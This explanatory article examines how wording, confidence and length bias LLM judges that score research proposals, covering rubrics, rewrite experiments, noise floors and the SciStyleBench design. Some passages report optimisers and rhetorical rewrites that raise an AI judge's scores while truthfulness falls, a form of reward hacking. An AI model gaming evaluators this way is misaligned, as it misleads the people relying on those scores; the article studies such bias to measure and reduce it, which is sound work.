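# How Wording and Style Bias Language Models That Score Research Proposals

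## What a language model is asked to judge in a research proposal

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to a written instruction. An LLM judge is an LLM that receives a text and a set of criteria and returns a score, a choice or a ranking. Developers first used LLM judges mainly to compare chatbot answers. Researchers now also use them to judge research proposals, meaning descriptions of research that nobody has yet carried out, from a one-paragraph idea to a full grant application.

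Scores often determine which proposals advance. Yet two versions of a proposal that describe the same study can receive different scores because one sounds more confident, is longer or emphasizes its novelty more. To test for this bias, we first need to establish what the score should depend on.

### Rubrics, scores and comparisons

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes evaluation by a language model as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the text under evaluation, C is the context (usually a prompt template with the criteria), ⊕ joins the two into one input, P is the model and E is the resulting evaluation. The model can therefore judge a proposal's scientific merit only through its wording.

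*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how judges score research ideas, uses a rubric of five criteria: novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. These criteria recur, with variations, across the field. Many prompts also describe what the points on each scale mean. On the ten-point scale in *Agentic-Ideation* (2026), a novelty score of 9 or 10 means a new paradigm or a unique solution to a long-standing problem, 5 or 6 means a standard application of known methods to a new domain, and 1 to 4 means derivative work. *More Than Can Be Said* (2026) uses a five-point scale, on which a feasibility score of 1 means a fundamental technical blocker and 5 means no obvious blocker.

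Dimensions with the same name can cover different things. *More Than Can Be Said* excludes budget and computing costs from feasibility, *Agentic-Ideation* includes the likelihood of success, and *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) defines feasibility as technical implementation and practicality. Feasibility scores from different systems are therefore not comparable.

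A language model can score each proposal alone or choose the better of two. Gu and colleagues report that models and humans agree more closely on these choices than on scores, and some idea-generating systems have abandoned absolute scores. *SciDER* (2026), which describes an automated research system, calls absolute scores noisy and poorly calibrated. Its judge ranks the ideas on each dimension, and the system converts each rank into a number, (n + 1 − rank)/n, where n is the number of ideas. With ten ideas, the first receives 1.0 and the last 0.1. The final score is a weighted sum over the dimensions.

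*Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a typical recent example of pairwise judging. It compares proposals from four idea-generating systems on 100 topics in natural language processing. For every pair, two judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, picked a winner or declared a tie on novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness. The researchers showed the judges each pair in both orders, told them to ignore length and formatting, and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their wins and losses.

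Two human researchers also ranked the proposals for ten of the topics. The judges and humans gave identical verdicts in 63.7–65.0% of comparisons and preferred opposite proposals in only 7.3–10.0%, while the two humans gave identical verdicts in 44.0%. This is fair evidence that the judges are broadly competent, but it is little evidence about whether wording biases them, since human readers may prefer the same polished texts.

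### Why the scores decide what gets executed

Language models produce ideas much faster than anyone can test them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises a well-known system from Chenglei Si's group at Stanford, which generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, about 200 of them unique. An LLM ranker then ran a Swiss tournament, in which each round pairs entries with similar records. The ranker agreed with human reviewers 53.3% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Human reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time, so the ranker's low agreement reflects the difficulty of the task as well as the ranker's weakness.

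In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the same group (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) later had 43 researchers carry out one idea each, which took an average of 103 hours per idea. At that rate, 200 ideas would take more than 20,000 hours of expert work. According to *AIM* (2026), obtaining reliable evidence about an idea takes the most resources in automated research, while proposing one takes comparatively few. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) treats full execution as the most trustworthy evaluation, but filters ideas first because execution takes so many resources.

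*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a project that used four reviewer prompts to shortlist ideas before any experiment began. All four prompts ran on Claude Opus 4.1, so any bias that model has towards a style of writing could have affected all four reviews.

In some fields, ideas can be tested automatically, so they don't need to be filtered first. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) presents a system that implements hundreds of ideas in parallel for two problems in language model training. This works when an idea can be written as code and its outcome measured as a number. For most research, the judge's opinion is still the only signal available for large numbers of proposals.

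Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, tested what happens when a system optimises for that opinion. They confined the generated hypotheses to two complete tables of machine-learning results so that they could check every claim exactly. An automatic optimiser then revised the generator's instructions and procedure to raise an LLM judge's ratings for novelty and quality. The ratings rose on both tables and for all three generating models, while the share of true claims fell by 46–68%. The result comes from a single optimiser run, and bolder claims may explain it as well as better phrasing would, but anyone who relied on those ratings would still have tested worse hypotheses.

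### Substance and presentation

To separate the influence of wording from everything else, Ji and colleagues represent an idea as a pair, I = (S, T). S is the scientific substance: the research problem, the mechanism of the method, the relations between variables, and the contributions that somebody could verify. T is the presentation, which includes length, rhetorical strength, narrative structure, expressed confidence and the framing of novelty. Let J(I, K) be the score that a judge gives to idea I with background information K, for example the abstracts of related papers. If a rewrite changes T into T′ and leaves S and K alone, the effect of the rewrite on the score is

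Δ = J((S, T′), K) − J((S, T), K).

If a judge responds only to substance, Δ stays close to zero. Bias, in this sense, is a systematic change in score when T changes and S does not. The change must be systematic because a judge may give the same text slightly different scores on two occasions, so one pair of scores proves very little.

Suppose a proposal reads: "We will test whether two worked examples in the prompt reduce a small model's arithmetic errors on 500 problems." A second version replaces "We will test" with "This groundbreaking study will transform machine reasoning by testing". The question, method and measure are unchanged. If the significance score rises from 5 to 7, and similar additions raise the scores of many other proposals, the model is giving higher scores for wording alone.

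S and T are not always easy to separate. "Groundbreaking" belongs to T, but "no earlier study has tested this" is a factual claim that a literature search could refute, so it arguably belongs to S. A longer version of a proposal may only repeat itself, but it may also name the dataset and the baseline, which makes the plan more definite and justifies a higher score for rigour. A test of style bias therefore needs good evidence that S did not change between versions.

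### When presentation should count

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* defines clarity as how well-articulated and easy to understand an idea is, and by that definition a clarity score should change with T. A muddled version of a good plan deserves a lower clarity score, but the muddled wording shouldn't also lower its scores for novelty or feasibility. When Ji and colleagues restyled research ideas, clarity scores changed most, which is partly justified, and feasibility scores changed second most, which is much harder to justify.

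A rubric also doesn't ensure that clarity counts only for its intended share of the overall mark. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had judges rate chatbot answers on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and also give an overall preference, with no instruction on how to weigh the five. Across the chatbots compared, and averaged over four judges, the style score correlated with the overall score at 0.999, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. This doesn't establish that style drove the overall score, because a judge that favours an answer for other reasons may mark up its style as well. Style may also matter more to users in chat answers than it does in science. Even so, the finding is a reason to inspect each dimension separately before relying on a total.

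Hedges, words such as "may" or "appears" that weaken a claim, are a harder case, as are boosters such as "clearly", which strengthen one. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a study of complete papers, distinguishes the confidence a sentence expresses from the substantive strength of its claim. In one of its examples, a problem "appears challenging" in the cautious version and "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the confident one. Both versions are meant to have the same scope and supporting evidence. But if an author changes "will reduce errors" to "may reduce errors in small models" after a disappointing pilot study, the hedge conveys information the judge should have, and a lower score may be right.

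If a judge marks hedges down, an author can gain by deleting them without adding any evidence, which puts honest authors at a disadvantage. There is some reason to penalise hedges, since cautious wording often accompanies weak evidence in ordinary writing. In a proposal, however, doubt is usually accurate because nobody yet knows the outcome. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judges, including GPT-4o, on model-written answers that contained expressions of certainty or uncertainty. All the judges showed a negative bias towards such expressions, and the bias was stronger when the expression signalled doubt.

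### Why a proposal is more exposed than a paper

If the abstract of a complete paper claims a large improvement, a judge can check the claim against the reported numbers, the baselines and the ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time). A proposal has no results to check. Some rubrics also tell the judge to assume success. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, for example, defines significance as the value of the contribution if the idea works as intended. The judge has to estimate a proposal's promise from a description whose wording can also persuade it.

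Human reviewers face the same difficulty. Si and colleagues studied 43 completed projects based on 24 AI-generated and 19 expert-written ideas, all of which reviewers had already scored as proposals. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the completed projects without knowing where the ideas came from. When scoring the proposals, reviewers often made their judgement conditional on a good outcome. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". When scoring the completed projects, almost all reviewers considered the measured performance, and they noticed missing baselines, high computing requirements and poor generality that reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

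The average effectiveness score of the AI-generated ideas fell from 6.00 to 4.13 on a ten-point scale, while that of the expert ideas fell only from 4.83 to 4.78. Much of one AI-generated idea's appeal came from a planned study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who executed the idea used an automatic evaluation instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then listed the lack of manual evaluation as a weakness. The planned human evaluation was also replaced in five other AI-generated ideas, but the overall pattern held when the researchers excluded all six.

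Si and colleagues show that readers of a proposal make assumptions in place of the missing results, and wording can influence those assumptions. They did not vary the wording of any idea, so we cannot tell from their data how much of the early enthusiasm came from style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that LLM reviewers also rewarded confident phrasing in complete papers, which include results.

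### Judge biases known before 2025

Most of the early evidence on judge bias comes from chatbot answers and from models of 2023 and 2024. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) defined twelve biases and built CALM, a framework that alters an answer or the judge's instructions and records how often the verdict stays the same. Across six judges, the verdict stayed the same in 57–83% of cases when the answers were reordered, 66–87% when a fake citation was added, and 86–93% when the comparison was repeated unchanged. Padding had less effect, with 88–98% of verdicts unchanged, and further tests showed that some judges preferred longer answers while others preferred shorter ones. The survey by Gu and colleagues lists similar tendencies and adds that judges tend to favor emojis, their own output, and specific figures and technical terms, whether or not these are correct. Feuer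 and colleagues compared the penalties for different faults. Inserting one salient factual error into each of a chatbot's answers lowered its score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

Later studies have examined these questions with scientific texts and newer models. Ji and colleagues restyled research ideas and also weakened the substance of some, to test whether judges would detect the difference. Macharla Vasu and colleagues rewrote 504 conference submissions to vary confidence and language proficiency separately, and gave them to reviewers that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some lessons from older work are now common practice. Ma and colleagues present every pair in both orders, and *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), a study of novelty judgements, calls the judge three times per order and averages the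 results. Reversing a pair leaves both texts unchanged, but confidence and novelty framing can't be reversed as exactly because any rewrite that changes them may also change the substance.

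## Writing versions of a proposal that differ only in wording

Stronger papers often have more polished and confident prose, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, so comparing a judge's scores for existing texts can't separate the effect of wording from that of quality. Researchers therefore have a language model reword a text, then compare the judge's scores for the two versions. Li and colleagues did this with 120 conference papers, Macharla Vasu and colleagues with 504, and Ji and colleagues with 600 research ideas drawn from published papers.

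The full procedure is to choose one feature, write down what must not change, rewrite the text in two opposite directions, add a neutral paraphrase, use the same rewriting model throughout, and check the result. None of the three studies includes every step.

### Choosing a feature and fixing the content

If a new version is longer, bolder and more technical, nobody can tell which difference changed the score. Li and colleagues therefore changed one feature at a time. They drew six features from AI conferences' reviewer guidelines: how assertively a paper claims novelty, how broadly it frames its scope, how much it emphasises favourable comparisons, how prominently it presents its contributions, how formal its technical language is, and how complex its vocabulary and syntax are. They acknowledge that the six overlap.

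Ji and colleagues presented ideas in five styles: verbose, visionary ("Grand Narrative"), overconfident, focused on novelty, and focused on applications. A further version, "Ultimate Hype", combines visionary framing with an emphasis on novelty and applications. It is probably closer to real promotional writing, but a score change can't be traced to any one of these elements.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues varied confidence by changing two features together, hedges and boosters. To separate the two, they later edited the rewrites with word lists and simple rules instead of a language model. Adding hedges to the confident versions raised their frequency from 0.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 words, while the frequency of boosters barely changed, from 3.2 to 3.3. A person can check such narrow edits one by one, but inserting words by rule may produce awkward sentences.

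The researcher then writes rules for what must stay the same. For a proposal, a good starting list is the one Ji and colleagues gave their human annotators: the research question, mechanism, variables, constraints, methodology and contribution. Macharla Vasu and colleagues wrote more detailed rules. Their rewriter had to keep every number, citation and technical term, add nothing new, and stay close to the original length so that a confident version would not also be longer. It also could not change the certainty of statements about earlier work. That rule is especially important for proposals because their case for novelty rests on such statements.

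The same researchers gave the model only one section of the paper at a time, so that it would not add content from the others. This precaution would suit a full grant application but is unnecessary for a one-paragraph idea, which has no other sections.

Researchers also choose how strongly to change the style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues asked for subtle changes that an experienced researcher might have written. Li and colleagues told their rewriter to confirm that every major section contained visible edits. Heavier rewriting makes an effect easier to detect, but it gives the rewriter more opportunities to alter the content.

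### Opposite directions and a paraphrase control

Suppose a judge scores a confident rewrite above the original. The judge may have rewarded the confidence, or the model may have tidied the prose while rewriting it. Let r be the effect of being rewritten at all, c₊ the effect of added confidence and c₋ the effect of reduced confidence. Then

J(confident) − J(original) = r + c₊

J(hedged) − J(original) = r + c₋

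J(confident) − J(hedged) = c₊ − c₋.

In the last line, r drops out if it is the same for both rewrites, which is the reason for rewriting in two directions. Li and colleagues produced both versions independently from the same original.

Rewriting a paper can itself affect its score. Two of the six LLM reviewers that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested scored the original papers above both the confident and the hedged versions. One possible reason is that the rewriter also had to delete every reference to an appendix, a change unrelated to confidence. The confident and hedged versions share this change, so it should not distort the comparison between them.

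Comparing a confident version with a hedged one doesn't show whether the judge rewards confidence or penalises doubt, and the two versions may not be equally far from the original. In the confidence study, the original papers contained 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6, so the hedged versions differed from the originals by about 17 times as much. Boosters changed by almost equal amounts, from 1.9 to 3.2 in the confident versions and to 0.7 in the hedged ones. A gap in scores between the two versions could therefore come mostly from the added doubt.

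To estimate r, the effect of rewording itself, the researcher can have the model that wrote the styled versions also write a neutral paraphrase, then subtract the original's score from the paraphrase's. Subtracting r from the score change for each style then gives an estimate of the effect of the style alone. This control is particularly useful for features without a natural opposite, such as visionary framing. The paraphrase should change about as much of the text as the styled versions do, because a lighter rewrite would underestimate r.

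Ji and colleagues included a paraphrase and a "Plain Core" version stripped of rhetoric, but no hedged counterpart to the overconfident version. The two studies of papers included versions with opposite wording but no paraphrase control. A researcher who used opposite versions and a paraphrase could measure how much confident wording raises the score and how much hedged wording lowers it, relative to neutral rewording.

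### Keeping one rewriting model

Macharla Vasu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for every rewrite, and Ji and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3. Li and colleagues gave identical instructions to two models. When the two opposite versions differed in their emphasis on favourable evidence, the average score gap between them under the standard review prompt was 0.30 points if GPT-5.5 did the rewriting and 0.63 if Opus 4.8 did. A researcher therefore shouldn't mix rewriters within one comparison. If one model wrote the confident versions and another the hedged ones, differences between the rewriters would look like effects of style.

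If only one model rewrites the proposals, the results describe that model's version of confident or visionary prose. The remedy is to repeat the whole set with a second model and analyse it separately, as Li and colleagues did. It also helps to choose a rewriter unrelated to the judges, which may favour text from related models. When the same model writes both versions, any such preference should affect them about equally.

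### An illustration

The following proposal is an invented illustration, not material from any of the studies. Bold type marks the places where the substance slipped.

| Version | Text | What slipped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | We will test whether a text message sent the day before an appointment reduces missed visits. At two clinics, we will randomly assign 800 patients to receive the message or no message, and compare the shares who miss their visit. | Nothing: this is the reference |
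| Verbose | In this project, we will carry out a test of whether sending patients a text message on the day before an appointment has the effect of reducing missed visits. The test will take place at two clinics, where we will randomly assign 800 patients, **balanced by age**, either to a group that receives the message or to a group that receives no message. We will then compare the two groups in terms of the shares of patients who miss their visit. | A new design detail |
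| Hedged | We hope to explore whether a text message sent the day before an appointment might reduce missed visits. At two clinics, we would aim to randomly assign **up to** 800 patients to receive the message or no message, and compare the shares who miss their visit. | A fixed sample became a maximum |
| Confident | We will clearly establish **that** a text message sent the day before an appointment reduces missed visits. At two clinics, we will randomly assign 800 patients to receive the message or no message, and compare the shares who miss their visit. | A question became a predicted result |
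| Visionary | We envision a future in which no patient misses out on care. As a bold step towards it, we will test whether a text message sent the day before an appointment reduces missed visits. At two clinics, we will randomly assign 800 patients to receive the message or no message, and compare the shares who miss their visit, **which will show how to cut missed visits in every hospital**. | The claim now extends beyond the two clinics |

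The researcher can easily fix all four slips by deleting "balanced by age", "up to" and the final clause of the visionary version, and by changing "that" to "whether" in the confident one. But the slips are also easy to overlook. A program that checked only the numbers would pass every version, because "two" and "800" appear in all of them.

A paraphrase control for the same passage might begin, "We will study whether patients miss fewer visits when they receive a text message the day before an appointment." This version rewords most of the original sentence without making it bolder, more cautious or much longer.

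Some phrases may still change the meaning after the repairs. "Clearly establish" suggests, unlike the plain version, that 800 patients are enough to settle the matter, and "would aim to" sounds less committed than "will".

### Checking that the substance survived

In the study of ideas, two annotators compared original texts with their rewrites. They judged whether the substance and scientific quality seemed the same and whether the differences were mainly stylistic. They settled their disagreements without seeing the judges' scores. Ji and colleagues report in their text that 93.1% of 320 pairs preserved the substance, but their table gives 92.5% of 240 pairs.

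The table covers 240 pairs, 40 for each of six kinds of rewrite, but the benchmark contains eight kinds that change only style, which would make 320 pairs at 40 each. The two missing kinds, novelty emphasis and application framing, probably account for the other 80 pairs, though the paper doesn't say so. If they do, 76 of those 80 preserved the substance.

Of the kinds listed, with 40 pairs each, the annotators found the substance intact in 39 paraphrases, 38 plain versions, 37 verbose, 37 overconfident, 36 visionary and 35 "Ultimate Hype" (87.5%). Heavier rhetoric may do more damage, but only four pairs separate the best kind from the worst. The figures for whether differences were mainly stylistic are harder to trust. Several kinds have 98.3%, which is impossible with 40 pairs if each pair receives one verdict, because every percentage would then be a multiple of 2.5.

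Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked all their papers automatically. Their first measure used embeddings, which turn a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The second compared the words and word pairs in each version, giving more weight to rarer ones. The third, AlignScore, is a trained model that estimates whether one text is factually consistent with another. The researchers also counted the sentences that the rewriter left unchanged. The last two rows of the table cover their rewrites for language proficiency.

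| Rewrite | Embedding similarity | Word similarity | AlignScore | Identical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 80.2% |
| Hedged | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.895 | 71.9% |
| Native-like | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.963 | 57.1% |
| Non-native-like | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.982 | 66.9% |

Li and colleagues instead used a program to compare each rewritten paper's citation keys, labels, links, equations, code blocks and bibliography files with those of the original. The program returned violations to the rewriter for repair, and the researchers discarded versions that still had violations or would not compile. These checks can detect a deleted equation but not an altered claim. The researchers relied on their instructions to the rewriter to preserve the meaning of the prose.

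The three sets of results are not comparable. A human pass rate of 93% and an AlignScore of 0.93 measure different things, and neither is a percentage of content preserved.

### How a rewrite can pass the checks and still change the claim

Verbose versions risk adding substance because Ji and colleagues define them as expanding the description with additional detail. Yet their annotators judged that 37 of 40 preserved the original substance, probably because everything in the original was still there, even if something had been added. By that standard, a version that added "balanced by age" would pass.

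A check therefore has to test both whether the rewrite keeps everything in the original and whether it adds anything. Macharla Vasu and colleagues computed AlignScore in both directions and averaged the two values. Separate values would be more informative, because a high score for keeping the original content can mask additions in the average.

Hedges cause a different problem because they can weaken the claim. The hedged papers had the lowest AlignScore, 0.895, which rose to 0.935 after the researchers removed hedges and boosters. They conclude that AlignScore is quite sensitive to such words. That sensitivity may be partly correct, since a consistency check should detect a weakened claim. Even without those words, the hedged papers scored below the confident ones, so other changes probably also lowered their scores.

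Boosters can strengthen a claim in the same way. Macharla Vasu and colleagues demonstrate their rewriting on passages from their own paper. In one, the original states that a rewrite "should preserve" the scientific content, and the confident version turns this requirement into a fact by stating that it "preserves" the content. In another, papers that "differ" in content and quality become papers that "invariably differ". The model made these changes even though they had instructed it not to change the strength or scope of any claim, so an instruction alone is not enough to prevent them.

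Embedding similarity is a poor way to find such slips. The researchers matched each passage with its closest counterpart and averaged the similarities over the paper. If 49 of 50 passages match perfectly and the other, which contains a changed claim, has a similarity of 0.90, the average is (49 × 1 + 0.90)/50 = 0.998, the same as for the hedged papers. A single changed word may lower a passage's similarity by much less than 0.10. Most sentences in these rewrites were also identical to the originals, which pushes the average towards 1 regardless of how the other sentences changed.

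Rewriters can also add interpretations. Li and colleagues allowed their rewriter to revise how a paper interprets its results, as long as it kept the reported values, the findings and the limits of the evidence. It could therefore describe a lead of 0.3 points on one dataset as a dependable advantage without changing any numbers. The structural checks can't show how often this happened. A proposal has no results to reinterpret, but a rewriter can invent a rationale. If it adds that messages work because most patients forget their appointments, a judge may credit the author with a mechanism they never proposed.

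For short proposals, the most reliable way to check that versions differ only in wording is probably a list of claims. Before any rewriting, a person lists the question, each design choice, each number with its qualifiers, and each statement about earlier work. Two readers who haven't seen the scores then compare every version with the list and mark any claims that were omitted, added, or made stronger or weaker. This takes too long for thousands of full papers, but it is practical for a few hundred one-paragraph ideas.

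### The objection that no rewrite is purely stylistic

Even with all these precautions, a sceptic could deny that two wordings ever have exactly the same substance. Readers can infer from word choice how committed an author is, and authors who know more may have better reasons to sound sure. On this view, a judge that responds to confidence is using evidence, so a score difference between two versions does not prove bias.

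The objection is right about individual pairs. It is much weaker against an average over many pairs, because the researcher can work out how much of that average the altered texts could explain. If a fraction q of the rewrites changed the substance, the average score change is

mean change = q × (change in altered pairs) + (1 − q) × (change in intact pairs).

The failure rate for "Ultimate Hype" is q = 0.125. If the average score rose by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale and the intact pairs did not move, the altered pairs would have had to rise by 0.5/0.125 = 4 points on average. Slips like those in the clinic example are unlikely to justify that large a rise. The calculation depends on the annotators having found the changes that matter, and it would not account for small shifts in meaning spread across nearly every pair. A researcher can also remove the flagged pairs and check whether the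 result holds.

A paired design also rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that confident proposals score higher because better researchers write them. Both versions come from the same proposal. Confidence may indicate something about authors in general, but here a model added it on instruction, and the author had learned nothing new.

That answers the objection well when a bolder version scores higher. Even if "clearly establish" counts as a new claim, no new method or evidence supports it, so a judge that raises the score is rewarding an assertion. The answer is less convincing when a hedged version scores lower, because a proposal that commits its author to less may deserve a lower score.

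In a proposal, the researcher can reduce this difficulty by hedging only the expected outcome and leaving the plan of work as firm as before. While the outcome is unknown, "whether a message might reduce missed visits" is nearly the same question as "whether a message reduces missed visits". But "we would aim to assign 800 patients" is a weaker commitment than "we will assign 800 patients". Hedging only the outcome therefore gives a fairer test of whether the judge penalises cautious wording.

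## Measuring the score change, with results for 600 research ideas

A language model usually picks each word of its answer partly at random, so a judge may give the same proposal a 6 one time and a 5 the next. Before interpreting a score difference between two versions of a proposal, a researcher needs to know the noise floor, which is the difference to expect when the judge scores the same text twice.

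### The noise floor

Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured this variation on complete papers. They drew ten papers at random and had each of six models, at default settings, review every paper ten times and rate it from 1 to 10. For each model, they calculated the standard deviation, or how far a paper's ratings typically lie from their average.

| Model | Standard deviation (σ) | Expected gap between two ratings of one paper |
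|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 VL | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.24 | 1.40 |

The last column follows from σ. Suppose that two scores of the same text, X and Y, come independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Their difference has an average of zero. Because the variances of independent scores add up, its standard deviation is √(σ² + σ²) = σ√2. For a normal variable centred on zero, the average absolute value is the standard deviation times √(2/π). Therefore

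E|X − Y| = σ√2 × √(2/π) = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ.

With σ = 0.5, the expected gap is 0.56 points. The formula is approximate because judges mostly give whole numbers. For example, a judge that gives a text 5 half the time and 6 the other half also has σ = 0.5, but its expected gap is 0.50 because two of its scores differ by one point half the time.

These values may not hold for one-paragraph ideas, which give a judge much less text, or for a model with other settings. Researchers have to repeat the measurement with the judge and the kind of text they are studying. Scoring every version several times and averaging the scores lowers the floor. The average of k scores has a standard deviation of σ/√k, so four scores per version would halve the expected gap from 0.56 to 0.28.

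### Describing the difference between two versions

The following scores are invented. A judge rated confident and hedged versions of ten proposals from 1 to 10, and a proposal needs at least 6 to advance.

| Proposal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Hedged | 6 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
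| Change | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The average signed change is +0.4, and the average absolute change, which ignores the signs, is 0.8. Random rises and falls tend to cancel in the signed average, leaving an error of about σ√2/√N for N proposals, or only 0.03 points with σ = 0.5 and 600 proposals. They don't cancel in the absolute average, so the 0.56 points of noise remain however many proposals the researcher adds.

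The average absolute change also detects small biases poorly. Suppose confident wording adds exactly 0.3 points to every proposal and σ is again 0.5. The expected absolute change rises only from 0.56 to 0.61, while the signed average over 600 proposals is 0.3, about ten times its standard error. Subtracting the noise floor of 0.56 from the absolute change would give 0.05, far below the true bias of 0.3.

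The preference ratio is the number of proposals whose confident version scored higher, divided by the number whose hedged version scored higher. Here those numbers are five and two, so the ratio is 2.5. The ratio leaves out the three ties, so a report should always give the share of ties with it. Five and two among 100 proposals would also give 2.5, even though the other 93 proposals showed no difference.

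The sign test shows whether such a result could easily arise by chance. If wording had no effect, each of the seven untied pairs would be equally likely to favour either version. The probability that five or more would favour a given version is (21 + 7 + 1)/128 = 0.23. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.45, so ten proposals are far too few to establish a preference. If 100 proposals split in the same proportions, 50 to 20 with 30 ties, the p-value would fall below 0.001. The test ignores the size of each change, so even a very small bias can produce a very small p-value.

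A decision flip occurs when only one version of a proposal reaches the acceptance line. Only the confident version passes for proposals 3, 5 and 9, and only the hedged version passes for proposal 10, so the flip rates are 30% and 10%. Noise also causes flips. If a proposal has an even chance of passing each time, two readings of the same text will disagree half the time. But noise favours neither version, so the gap of 20 percentage points between the two rates is a better sign of bias than their total of 40%. Flip rates also depend on where the acceptance line is set. A judge that gives almost every proposal 7 or 8 will produce hardly any flips at a line of 6, however strongly it prefers confident wording.

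### Why low scores rise and high scores fall

Many studies compare a rewritten text with its original, which can mislead when researchers sort the texts by their original scores. Li and colleagues sorted their 120 complete papers by the score each LLM reviewer had given the unmodified version. After a rewrite that emphasised favourable evidence, papers that started at 1–3 gained 1.05 points on average, while those that started at 8–10 lost 0.19.

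Low-scoring papers gained points even when the rewrite made them more modest, which weakens the conclusion that rhetoric helps weak papers and harms strong ones. With GPT-5.5 as both rewriter and reviewer, papers that started at 1–3 gained 0.58 points when the new version claimed novelty more assertively and 0.50 when it did so more cautiously. GPT-5 mini lowered its scores for papers it had first rated 8–10, by 0.77 points for the assertive version and 1.81 for the cautious one.

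Regression to the mean could explain much of this pattern. Some papers with a first score of 9 would average 9 over many readings, while others would average 8 and were lucky once. That luck is unlikely to recur on the next reading, so the group's average falls. Low scores tend to rise for the same reason.

Let μ be the judge's average score across all papers, let τ be the standard deviation of the papers' long-run averages, and let σ be the noise as before. Under normal distributions, the expected second score is

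μ + ρ × (first score − μ), where ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If μ = 6, τ = 1 and σ = 0.5, then ρ = 0.8. When the same text is scored again, a paper that first received 9 averages 8.4, and one that first received 3 averages 3.6. With σ = 1.24, the value for Gemini 3.5 Flash, ρ falls to 0.39, and the expected second score for the paper that received 9 is only 7.2.

Li and colleagues note that regression to the mean may account for part of the pattern, as may the limits of the scale, since a paper near the top has little room to rise. When they sorted the same papers by human ratings, the effect of rewriting did not consistently grow or shrink with quality. This fits regression to the mean, because human ratings do not share the random errors in the LLM reviewer's scores, so sorting by them should produce much less regression.

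Comparing two opposite rewrites with each other avoids the problem, because subtracting one score from the other removes both the luck in the first score and the effect of being rewritten. For the low-scoring papers that GPT-5.5 rewrote and reviewed, the assertive version scored only 0.08 points higher than the cautious one, so the direction of the rewrite explains almost none of their gain. For the high-scoring papers that GPT-5 mini reviewed, the assertive version scored 1.04 points higher, and regression to the mean cannot explain that gap because both versions started from the same scores. The limits of the scale can still shrink the difference, and the study found the clearest differences for papers with middling first scores.

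A researcher who has only one rewritten version of each paper can score every original twice, group the papers by the first score, and measure the change from the second score to the rewrite's score. Random error in the first score can then affect a paper's group without affecting the baseline.

### The design of SciStyleBench

Ji and colleagues' benchmark, SciStyleBench, contains 600 ideas from papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two machine learning conferences. The ideas cover fields including computer science, biology, mathematics, astronomy and economics. Each idea has 15 versions, including the original.

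| Group | Versions | Substance compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Original, paraphrase, plain | Same |
| Single style | Verbose, visionary, overconfident, novelty emphasis, application framing | Same |
| Combined style | "Ultimate Hype" | Same |
| Changed substance | "Hollow", with its support removed | Weaker |
| | "Flawed", with faults in its logic | Weaker |
| | "Enriched", with useful information added | Stronger |
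| Style and substance | "Deceptive Hollow": hollow, visionary and focused on novelty | Weaker |
| | "Confident Flaw": flawed and overconfident | Weaker |
| | "Verbose Enriched": enriched and verbose | Stronger |

The versions in the last two groups change the substance of the idea so that the benchmark also tests whether a judge responds to differences in research quality.

Every judge scored the ideas under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the idea. In the second, it also saw papers from a fixed collection for the relevant field. In the third, it saw the idea and the 50 papers most relevant to it, which the researchers retrieved from OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, with Crossref as a supplement. The judge received only the papers' titles and abstracts.

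The researchers based each literature search on the idea's original wording and gave all 15 versions the same papers in the same order. If they had searched separately for each version, a visionary rewrite might have retrieved different papers from a plain one, and those papers could have changed the score. With 600 ideas in 15 versions each, the benchmark has 9,000 texts to score under each condition, or 27,000 in total.

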